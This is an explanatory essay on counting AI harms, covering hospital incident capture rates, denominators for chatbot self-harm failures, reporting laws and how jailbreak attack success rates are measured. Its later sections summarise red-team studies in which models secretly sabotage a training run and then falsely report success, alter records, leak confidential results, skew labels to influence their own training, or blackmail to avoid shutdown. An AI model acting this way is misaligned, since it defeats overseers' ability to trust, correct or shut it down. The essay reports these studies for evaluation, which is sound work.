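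The three methods found 393 injuries in total. Chart review accounted for 354, the automated search for 35 and incident reports for 4, or about 1%. Chart review found about ten times as many injuries as the automated search, which is the "ten times" in the title, and almost 90 times as many as incident reports.

Staff did not report any of the eight injuries that ended in death, even though these were the most serious cases. All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

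The 1% is weaker evidence against incident reporting than it appears, for two reasons. First, the researchers counted any physical injury that care had contributed to and that needed extra monitoring or treatment, whether or not it was preventable. A nurse may reasonably not think of a known side effect of a necessary drug as an incident. Second, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the chart-review method, paid for part of the study, and all the researchers had links to the institute.

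A government investigation reached a similar conclusion with a national sample. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had physicians review the charts of patients discharged in October 2008 who were covered by Medicare, which mainly insures people aged 65 and over. It then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained each injury the physicians had found. According to *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the systems had captured 40 of the 293 injuries (14%) across 189 hospitals. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the hospitals were searching for records about two years old and may have been reluctant to share some of them.

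Staff were again no more likely to report serious injuries than other ones, reporting only two of the 18 that caused death or permanent disability. The type of event mattered more. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 catheter-related injuries. Suppose a hospital has 10 falls and 100 catheter-related injuries in a year. At these rates, its safety officer would receive about ten reports of falls and six of catheter-related injuries, and might spend most of her budget on preventing falls.

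Investigators asked the hospitals' administrators why staff had not reported the injuries. For 62% of all the injuries, the administrators thought that staff had not considered the injury something to report because, for example, there had been no obvious mistake, the injury was an expected side effect, or it happened so often that people had stopped noticing. Another 25% were of a type that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews kept a list of events that staff had to report.

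A later investigation used patients discharged in October 2018. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that hospitals failed to capture 49% of 266 injuries, and that it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. They had therefore captured between 35% and 51%. This range isn't directly comparable with the earlier 14%, because it also includes injuries that hospitals picked up through other surveillance systems. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* again attributes many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm.

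| Comparison | Period | Injuries in the fuller record | Share captured by hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classen and colleagues | 2004 | 393 | 1% |
| HHS OIG, 2012 | 2008 | 293 | 14% |
| HHS OIG, 2025 | 2018 | 266 | 35–51%, including other surveillance |

National authorities see even less than hospitals do. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) covers the next step, when hospitals pass on what they have captured to state governments and the agency that runs Medicare. Good reporting in one place also may not carry over to another. Hospital staff reported every fall in the 2008 sample, but nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay, according to a 2025 finding listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*.

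### Routine flights

Chart review can find an injury only if somebody wrote down signs of it. Airlines avoid this limitation with the Line Operations Safety Audit, in which a trained observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary flights and notes the hazards the crew faces, the errors it makes and how it deals with both. The airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observer sees. The audit includes flights on which nothing went wrong, errors that the crew quickly corrected, and errors that the crew never noticed and so could not have reported.

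These audits don't yield a capture rate like the 14% from the hospitals. Observers leave out crew names, so nobody can match an error to an incident report. An airline can compare only overall patterns, such as whether a problem that dominates pilots' reports is also common on observed flights. Pilots may also fly more carefully when someone is observing them.

Aviation has a very high capture rate for collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that the FAA's systems receive reports of 91% of them. A bird strike is easy to identify and often leaves a mark, and few people would blame the pilot. Many people can also report one. At least ten other sources supplement the main reporting system, and air traffic staff alone supply 7% of the reports in the FAA's database.

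### Carrying the results over to chatbots

The regulator cannot tell from her fifty reports which of these capture rates is closest to the chatbot's. If the reports covered 14% of its failures, the total would be about 360. At the 1% from Classen and colleagues it would be 5,000, and at the rate for bird strikes only 55. Estimates vary widely even within hospitals. A 2016 review, cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, put voluntary reports at about 4% of what trigger-based chart review finds.

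The reasons hospital staff didn't report injuries probably apply to AI systems better than the numbers do. Staff overlooked injuries that were common, expected or involved no obvious mistake. People who use a chatbot every day may likewise stop noticing that it invents references or leaves out warnings. Administrators also worried that sudden events, such as falls, were reported more often than harms that develop slowly, such as blood clots. Reports on chatbots could similarly include one that recommends bleach but omit one that encourages a lonely user's delusions over several months, because each message may look too minor to report.

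Some injuries also became apparent only after the patient went home. Harm from a chatbot usually happens after the conversation ends, and the AI company has less to review than a hospital does. A chart describes what happened to the patient, at least until discharge, while a conversation log contains only what the user and the chatbot wrote. Reviewers who read the log of the bromide case could have judged the advice, but they wouldn't have learned of the psychosis.

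In another respect the company is better off. It may already have a complete, searchable log of its conversations, whereas chart reviewers depend on what busy doctors and nurses chose to write down.

California's records are harder to imitate. The DMV deals with a few companies that operate identifiable fleets, and a collision is fairly easy to define. Chatbot failures have no comparably clear definition, and few laws require companies to report them. As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions to have adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. Even a good law would depend on companies noticing their failures, and a collision is easier to notice than a chatbot failure.

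In practice, hospitals and chatbots differ most in how often things go wrong. About a third of the patients in the study by Classen and colleagues suffered an injury, so 795 charts were enough to find many injuries. If a chatbot fails in one conversation in 5,000, a random sample of 795 conversations has an 85% chance of containing no failures. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, reviewed 20 randomly chosen records a month at a Swedish hospital for four years. Reviewing 20 of the chatbot's conversations a month would find one failure about every 21 years on average.

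## Attempts to put a denominator under AI harm counts

An overseer who can't read enough conversations to find rare failures can instead divide a count of harms by an estimate of the use that produced them. California can do this for self-driving cars because companies report their miles. For most AI systems, somebody first has to decide what to count as use, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions.

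### Three denominators for the same harms

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, describes three possible denominators for AI in hospitals:

- each *model output*, such as a risk score, whether or not a clinician ever sees it
- each *AI-assisted decision*, in which the system recommends something and a clinician responds
- each *patient encounter* in which an AI system is active in any way

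Suppose two hospitals each record 40 serious harms in a year that involved an AI system.

| Denominator | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 40 in 4,000,000 (1 in 100,000) | 40 in 2,000,000 (1 in 50,000) |
| AI-assisted decisions | 40 in 80,000 (1 in 2,000) | 40 in 100,000 (1 in 2,500) |
| Patient encounters | 40 in 20,000 (1 in 500) | 40 in 16,000 (1 in 400) |

Hospital A looks safer per output and per encounter, while Hospital B looks safer per decision. The rate per output is also easy to improve without helping anyone. If Hospital A's software updates its risk scores three times as often, the rate falls to 1 in 300,000, but the same 40 patients come to harm.

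Santoro argues that each denominator implies a different view of who is responsible. A rate per output directs attention to the developer, while a rate per encounter directs it to the hospital. Outputs, encounters and AI-assisted decisions also differ in how easily a hospital can measure them. Encounters are the easiest to estimate, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that determined the treatment. A single stay can produce hundreds of outputs, and hospital software doesn't keep the records needed to trace a harm to one of them. Hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions directly if electronic health records marked them, but most don't.

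Decisions are probably the best denominator for an overseer who wants to know whether clinicians can safely follow the system's advice. But only a comparison with similar patients treated without AI could show whether AI caused the harm.

The best denominator depends on the decision the overseer has to make. If a health chatbot fails in one conversation in 5,000, its developer can use that rate to compare two versions. The yearly risk per user is more useful for a public warning. Someone who consults the chatbot every week has about a 1% chance of at least one failure in a year.

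Outside medicine, the denominator may not exist. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI influences. Nobody keeps a register of deepfakes either, or has settled whether to count the files made, the people who see them or the times they could do damage.

### From a question to a trend

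Mengesha and colleagues begin with a precisely worded question, which they divide into four parts under the acronym SORT. Their question about chatbots and self-harm looks like this:

| Part | In the self-harm question |
|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them |
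| Timeframe | One calendar year |

The subject and opportunity together define the denominator. Here it includes only conversations in which the chatbot could have failed in this way, so millions of requests for recipes don't lower the rate.

The next step is to estimate harm and exposure separately, using the best evidence available for each. Mengesha and colleagues rank this evidence in four tiers. Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, tier 2 is an estimate that combines several partial sources, tier 3 is a plausible range suggested by experts, and tier 4 is a decision to give no estimate. Confidence in the final result can be no higher than confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

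Mengesha and colleagues combined two tiers of evidence to estimate the crash rate of self-driving cars. They had tier 1 evidence for crashes, because companies reported 537 to the US road-safety regulator in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Their mileage evidence was only tier 2 and came from a trade association and announcements by Waymo, a robotaxi company. They estimated 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the estimated crash rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles.

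The 2025 mileage depends on Waymo's share of the industry, for which there were two figures, 49% and 68%. Using only 49% would lower the 2025 rate to about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using only 68% would raise it to about 7.5. Both rates are below 9.4, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its size. The 68% figure is a poor guide to mileage because it is Waymo's share of crash reports. If Waymo crashes less often per mile than its competitors, it drives more than 68% of the miles.

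The last step compares the growth of harm, *H*, with the growth of exposure, *E*:

trend in harm per exposure = ln(H₂ ÷ H₁) − ln(E₂ ÷ E₁)

A negative result means that each use has become less harmful. Mengesha and colleagues combine this trend with the trend in exposure to sort the question into one of four categories:

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
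| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

They treat changes of less than about 5% as flat and the question as unclassifiable. The categories describe only the direction of change. A harm that affects ten people and one that affects ten million can both be "Mitigating", so the label needs the underlying numbers beside it.

### Composite stories in the database

Before estimating the true number of self-harm failures, Mengesha and colleagues looked for a minimum number in the AI Incident Database. They used a language model to select the entries that matched their question and count the harms each one described. The count for 2024 was two harms, from two entries that each described one suicide. For 2025, it was between 10,014 and 110,025, from 12 entries.

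Six of the 12 entries described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three were composite stories, which report a pattern instead of a single event. Two of the composite stories accounted for almost all of the increase. One covered an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms, including suicide. The other covered OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

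OpenAI's statement was about people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT answered them well. Those people belong in the denominator. Counting them all as cases of harm is like counting every hospital admission as a medical error.

Entries about individual cases rose from two to six, so an overseer could use the same database to report either that harm had tripled or that it had grown at least 5,000-fold. The mistake had little effect here because even 110,025 is less than 3% of the final estimate for 2025, but it could have a large effect for a type of harm with no other data source. Mengesha and colleagues found the composite stories by reading the entries, and they recommend that other analysts also check the model's matches.

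### The self-harm estimate step by step

No company publishes the number of conversations that fit the self-harm question. Mengesha and colleagues took the roughly 18% of ChatGPT's weekly users who live in the US, then used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale that number up to cover other chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

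OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to every chatbot and every month, counting one conversation per affected user per week. For 2024, with an average of about 52 million users, this gives 78,000 conversations a week, or about 4 million in the year. For 2025, it gives about 12 million.

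They then needed the share of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly. They took it from OpenAI's tests of successive default models.

| Period | Assumed share of undesired responses |
|---|---|
| January 2024 to July 2025 | 60% |
| August and September 2025 | 20% |
| October to December 2025 | 8% |

For 2024, 60% of 4 million is 2.4 million. In 2025 the number of users grew quickly, so about 44% of the year's relevant conversations took place by July, 20% in August and September, and 36% in the last three months:

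0.44 × 60% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.36 × 8% ≈ 33%

Harm rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level while exposure tripled from 4 million to 12 million. In natural logs, the trend in harm per exposure is 0.51 − 1.10 = −0.59, which means the rate fell to 55% of its earlier level. Mengesha and colleagues classify the result as Mitigating, with medium confidence.

The yearly figures don't show how 2025 changed from month to month. No month had a failure rate of 33%. On the same assumptions, undesired conversations peaked at roughly 640,000 in July and fell to about 130,000 in December, even though the year's total was higher than in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

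The 59% weight they give to Mitigating is also more conservative than it looks. They allowed the harm estimates to be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. With those margins, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of simulated runs and rises in about 14%. The classifier counts only the difference between those shares, about 68%, as classifiable and divides it between Mitigating and Escalating.

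### Testing the assumptions

The simulation treats errors in the harm and exposure estimates as independent, but Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a failure rate. If they counted 20% too many conversations, both estimates would be 20% too high and the rate would stay the same. The conclusion that chatbots became safer therefore depends almost entirely on the failure rates of 60%, 20% and 8%.

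Those rates are probably too high for ordinary use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, so the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". If the true rates were a tenth as high in both years, the totals would be 240,000 failures in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The rate would still have fallen by 45%, because dividing both years' rates by the same number doesn't change the percentage decline.

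The assumed improvement may also be too large. When clinicians compared answers to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, they found 52% fewer undesired answers from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. A 52% reduction from 60% would leave a rate of 29%, not the assumed 8%. Using 29% for all of August to December would put the 2025 average at about 43% and the number of failures at 5.1 million. The question would still be Mitigating with this smaller improvement.

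The overall failure rate could have fallen between 2024 and 2025 even if other companies' chatbots did not improve as ChatGPT did. Extending OpenAI's figures to those chatbots is uncertain because ChatGPT's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, and Google had published no similar data for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot, by May 2026. But if ChatGPT handled two thirds of the relevant conversations in 2025 and every other chatbot still failed 60% of the time, the overall rate would be about 42%, which is lower than in 2024.

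Other chatbots may have started with a lower failure rate. If they failed in only 20% of relevant conversations in 2024, the overall rate that year would have been 52%. For the overall rate to stay at 52% in 2025, their failure rate would have had to rise to about 89%, which seems unlikely. We can therefore be fairly confident that the national rate fell, if OpenAI's own figures are roughly right.

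A national average may still hide a group for whom chatbots became more dangerous. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025 and is popular with teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues note that such platforms tend to validate what users think instead of challenging it, and that most well-known suicide cases involve teenagers. They suggest analysing teenagers and character platforms separately.

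The exposure estimate also has a weakness. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues applied it to 2024 as well. Exposure still grew unless the share was at least three times as high in 2024. A smaller difference would change the number of conversations but not the category.

Mengesha and colleagues decided that the evidence on several other harms was too weak to classify them. They could not establish how many wrongful arrests in the US result from facial recognition, because they found only a few documented cases a year and no national count of police searches. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams are even harder to assess, because the denominator should include failed attempts, which attackers don't disclose.

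### Rates that companies publish

OpenAI's October 2025 figures are unusual because they include denominators. The company published two for each type of distress:

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the second row, the share of messages is lower than the share of users, even though it includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts and the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. If 10,000 people each sent 100 messages in a week, these percentages would correspond to 15 people and 500 messages.

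Readers can easily confuse a share of users with a share of conversations. A German technology news report, heise's *ChatGPT*, described the 0.15% as a share of weekly conversations and calculated that 800 million users would produce 1.2 million conversations about suicide and self-harm. The 1.2 million should be a count of people, each of whom may have several such conversations in a week. Multiplying it by 52 to get the number of people affected in a year would also be wrong, because many of the same people could be counted in more than one week.

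The percentages depend on how well OpenAI detects rare conversations. The company warns that small measurement differences can change them considerably and that it must tolerate some false alarms to find enough real cases. If it wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms. If it also missed half of the real cases, the true share would be about 0.2%. OpenAI would need to publish its precision and recall for outsiders to make this correction.

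These figures describe how often users are in distress. OpenAI gives much less information about how often ChatGPT responds badly to them. It estimates that undesired responses about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in real use, but does not give the rate before or after. A fall from 20% to 7% and a fall from 2% to 0.7% would both be 65% reductions. If each of the 1.2 million users had one such conversation a week, a 7% rate would mean 84,000 bad responses a week, and a 0.7% rate would mean 8,400.

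Social media platforms have published failure rates for longer than AI developers have. In November 2020, Facebook estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 content views were of hate speech. YouTube reported in 2021 that videos breaking its rules accounted for 0.16% to 0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020. Both companies calculate these rates by reviewing samples of what people saw, so the rates include violations that nobody reported.

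Views are a sensible denominator for content that does more damage as it spreads, because a hateful post counts once each time someone sees it. But a threatening message may be seen only once, by the person it was meant to frighten, and would barely affect the rate. The companies also decide what counts as a violation, so a change in their rules can look like a change in the content.

A chatbot developer could publish a similar figure, such as how many of every 10,000 health conversations contain dangerous health advice. The regulator could then compare this year's chatbot with last year's, as long as the developer kept its definitions the same or recalculated the old rate when they changed.

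### Large denominators and serious harm

Any of these rates can make a serious problem look negligible. OpenAI calls conversations that suggest psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare", and 0.15% sounds small. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* points out that 0.15% of 800 million users is 1.2 million people a week. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the same rate, that would be at least 1.35 million people.

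A failure rate can also fall without anyone becoming safer. If more people start using a health chatbot to count calories, its failures per conversation will decline even if it gives just as much dangerous advice about medicines. A company that can choose its own denominator therefore has an incentive to choose a large one.

Dropping the denominator would only bring back the problem of the regulator's fifty reports. It would be better to publish the count, the rate, the severity of the failures and the groups they affected together. This invented example covers a year of health conversations:

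| | All users | Under 18 | 18 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000,000 | 500,000 | 9,500,000 |
| Failures | 2,000 | 150 | 1,850 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 1 in 5,135 |
| Failures causing serious injury | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Serious injury rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 8,333 | 1 in 237,500 |

Children are about 28 times as likely as adults to suffer a serious injury per conversation, although the overall failure rate is only moderately higher for children. A regulator who saw only the overall failure rate, which gives little cause for alarm, would have no reason to ask for protections aimed at children.

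Santoro makes a similar argument about hospitals. He wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway, because an average can hide the fact that a system works badly for a minority of patients when it works well for most.

Rates broken down by user group are harder to produce and interpret. If a group has only three serious injuries, one more would raise its rate by a third, so small groups need several years of data or a clearly stated margin of error. The company also has to know which group each user belongs to, and many people would rather not tell a chatbot their age or race. Reporting rates for a few groups at particular risk may be more practical than reporting them for every combination.

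### What reporting laws require

Companies could be required to supply exposure data with their incident reports, but the main AI reporting laws do not clearly demand it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services the date of a critical safety incident, why it qualifies, what happened and whether it involved internal use of a model. These four items do not include how much the model is used. From 2027 the office must also produce a yearly summary of these incidents.

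New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027 and requires similar information. Mengesha and colleagues describe both laws as limited to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither would have covered the case of the man poisoned by sodium bromide. A missing denominator also matters less for the rare, severe failures these laws cover, because a single one may justify action.

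The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm and has separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and high-risk systems. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal.

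Companies that sign the code agree to report serious harm to a person's health within 15 days of learning that their model was involved. A case like the bromide poisoning might qualify, if the company heard about it. The report must cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. It must also include any related patterns from monitoring, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". This monitoring data is the closest the report comes to exposure data, but a company could list 500 near misses without saying how many conversations it searched.

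The code also requires companies to describe, before releasing a model, how people have used it and are expected to use it, but it doesn't require numbers. Companies must estimate the probability of the most serious risks, though they may answer with a word such as "unlikely". They must also supply at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only the most flattering or alarming ones. Because these examples come from tests, they can't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

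The European Commission had expected companies to start reporting serious incidents with high-risk AI systems in August 2026. These systems include software that sorts job applications, scores loan applicants or assists in surgery. The EU has since postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Because the reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, it will probably have little effect before those dates.

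The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has a field for the estimated number of users affected, but none for the total number of users, the number of systems in operation or the number of decisions they made. If a company reports that its hiring software wrongly rejected 40 people, the authority can't tell from the form whether the software assessed 400 applicants or 4 million.

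The omission is surprising because the form closely resembles the European Commission's *Manufacturer Incident Report*, which companies use for medical devices. The AI form even has fields for a serial number, a batch number and the "manufacturer awareness date". But according to the compliance firm RegDesk, the medical-device form requires the numbers of similar incidents and of devices on the market, for the current year and the three before it. With those numbers, an authority can calculate whether incidents are rising faster than sales. For AI, the number of systems sold would be less useful than the number of decisions or conversations, since one hiring system may assess a hundred applicants and another a million.

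## Red-team findings compared with behaviour in real use

An exact denominator is little help if it counts the wrong cases. In a red-team report, it counts only hostile prompts.

Red teams usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of adversarial attempts, or of attacked goals, that produce the unwanted output. A goal is what the attacker wants, such as instructions for setting up a phishing website, and a tester may make hundreds of attempts at each one. If she makes 100 attempts at each of ten goals and succeeds once per goal, the rate is 1% if counted by attempt and 100% if counted by goal.

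### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose a certain prompt leads a chatbot to give dangerous advice 0.1% of the time. Each reply then has a 99.9% chance of being safe. If the replies are independent and *p* is the chance of a dangerous one, the chance of getting at least one dangerous reply in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For 1,000 attempts this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%.

| Attempts | p = 0.02% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
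|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 2% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 86% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The 0.1% and 63% figures are both correct. A patient who asks once faces a 0.1% risk. An attacker who needs only one set of instructions can ignore refusals and keep trying, so 63% is the better guide to what she can achieve. Overseers make a mistake when they treat 63% as the patient's risk.

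Overseers also can't reliably calculate the success rate for single attempts from the rate for repeated attempts, or the reverse, because some prompts succeed more often than others. For example, 100 prompts might succeed 10% of the time on average. If each has a 10% chance per attempt, about 99 of them will succeed at least once in 50 attempts. If ten always work and the other 90 never do, only ten will.

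### Comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. Their main examples are studies of jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

In one of these studies, Huang and colleagues reported that a new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of goals against a version of Meta's Llama 2 model, while an established method succeeded on 31%. They generated 392 replies per goal for the new method (eight under each of 49 settings) and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but generated only one reply per goal for the established method. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year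 survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

They then reran part of the experiment with the same 100 prompts, generating 49 replies to each prompt under each setting. With one reply per prompt, the success rate stayed at about 20% under nearly every setting. When a prompt counted as successful if any of its 49 replies succeeded, the rate rose as the settings made the model's replies more random. Extra randomness made many prompts less likely to work, but it also raised others from almost no chance to a small one, and many of those succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

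A larger study by Chu and colleagues allowed about 50 attempts for each of 17 jailbreaks, but only one attempt for the plain request. On one Llama 2 model, 31% of the plain requests succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak, and succeeded on 83% of them. In the original study, the best jailbreak reached 88% and most stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness may have come from repeated attempts.

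Some of the supposedly harmful requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activities. A model that answers a harmless request sensibly still loses marks for safety.

The judge, usually another AI model, can also distort a comparison. In one of the paper's examples, half of the attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the replies from each. Yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false alarms than misses on one system and the reverse on the other. Statisticians can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates on each system, but researchers seldom report those rates.

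An overseer who receives an attack success rate should therefore ask how many attempts the testers made per goal, what the goals were and how accurate the judge was. Chouldechova and colleagues don't extend these criticisms to red-teaming that looks only for examples of failures.

### Cases chosen because they show harm

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) openly describe this kind of search in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published on Anthropic's research blog. They set out to "actively look for substantial agentic misalignment", meaning cases in which an AI agent works against the people who gave it a task. They also looked for agents that help users do harm. They aimed to give developers concrete failures to measure and prevent.

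The researchers imagined situations in which misbehaviour would matter, set them in fictional workplaces and ran them with Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the other people and tests the agent. They then read the transcripts and published the most compelling ones.

In the first case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro plays a research agent that has objected to an experiment on another AI model. The project lead overrules it. Gemini replaces a file that the training run needs with one full of zeros, so the run finishes normally but changes nothing. It then reports success, and admits what it did only when the project lead asks direct questions about the run.

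Lynch and colleagues followed up the main cases by running fixed scenarios 20 times per model, with another AI model, GPT-5.5, judging the results.

| Behaviour counted | Most frequent | Least frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly changing a training run | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 | Ten models, 0 of 20 each |
| Altering company records to protect a founder | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0 of 20 each |
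| Sending confidential safety results outside the company | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | Six models, 0 of 20 each |

Twenty runs leave a wide margin of error. The 95% interval for 11 of 20 is about 34% to 74%, and a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%. These intervals cover only the luck of rerunning one scenario. To predict failures in real use, an overseer needs two quantities:

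failures per task = how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it

If a real agent met a situation like Gemini's in one task per million, and misbehaved in 55% of those tasks, it would secretly sabotage about one task in 1.8 million. If the situation arose in one task per thousand, it would sabotage about one in 1,800. The experiment provides an estimate of the misbehaviour rate in one fictional version of the situation, but no estimate of how often such situations arise in real use.

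The table is also a poor basis for ranking models. The researchers refined the sabotage scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that another model's low rate may mean only that they never found the version of the scenario most likely to make that model misbehave.

Sometimes a published transcript and the rate reported with it concern different behaviour. In the last case study, Claude Opus 4.5 encourages a worried employee to raise a suppressed safety result outside the company and helps her word the message. The accompanying count includes only disclosures that a model made itself, and Opus 4.5 made none in 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automated way to count the coaching, so readers have no estimate of how often it happened.

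One of their experiments supports a stronger conclusion because it has a control condition. The researchers asked AI judges to label transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction. When the prompt said that a truthful label would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequence, it gave the wrong label 17% of the time. The transcripts and correct answers were the same, so the stated consequence must have caused most of the errors. But the researchers chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the 86% is not an error rate for AI judges in general.

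### The dispute over anecdotes

A year earlier, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by twelve researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, had criticised research on *scheming* for relying on striking examples. An AI system is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users don't want. The paper compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

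In a famous anecdote, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words. But they noted her most impressive signs without recording how often she produced meaningless combinations, so nobody could tell whether "water bird" was more than luck. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted another chimpanzee's signs. He found that its trainers had been unconsciously prompting it, and funding for the field collapsed.

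Summerfield and colleagues see a similar problem in a well-known story from OpenAI's GPT-4 safety document. GPT-4 supposedly pretended to be blind while trying to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block bots. People who retell it often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Since the full prompts and transcript are not public, outsiders can't tell how much other help the model had.

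Summerfield and colleagues also object to scenarios that leave a model few alternatives. In an earlier Anthropic study, models blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being shut down, but the researchers had put the models under strong pressure and closed off their other ways of reaching their goal. Summerfield and colleagues argue that such results are weak evidence of how often models would do this in less contrived situations. They recommend that researchers publish counts beside their examples, describe the circumstances and include control conditions.

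Researchers who build such tests accept much of this but defend single examples as a way to disprove universal claims, such as the claim that a model always follows its developer's rules. A single sufficiently sophisticated act can also show that a model has a capability. Defenders of the blackmail study point out that the researchers presented it as a stress test from the start.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that anecdotes aren't good enough evidence, even when the worst case would be terrible. They give the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. One bad call doesn't show whether she is cheating or made a mistake, and people need to know which to predict her next call. Summerfield and colleagues also reject using high stakes to justify a lower standard of evidence, since exaggerated claims could discredit the whole field.

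The two sides disagree less than it seems. The criticism is convincing when researchers use a transcript to argue that a model *tends* to scheme, but much weaker when they use it to show that a safeguard can fail. High stakes, such as a failure that could kill many people, may justify acting on weak evidence, but they don't make the evidence stronger. The 2026 case studies adopt several of the recommendations, including repeated runs and published transcripts. But rerunning an invented scenario can't establish how often real users or agents will encounter something like it.

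### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to answer that question by starting from what users actually write. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called deployment simulation.

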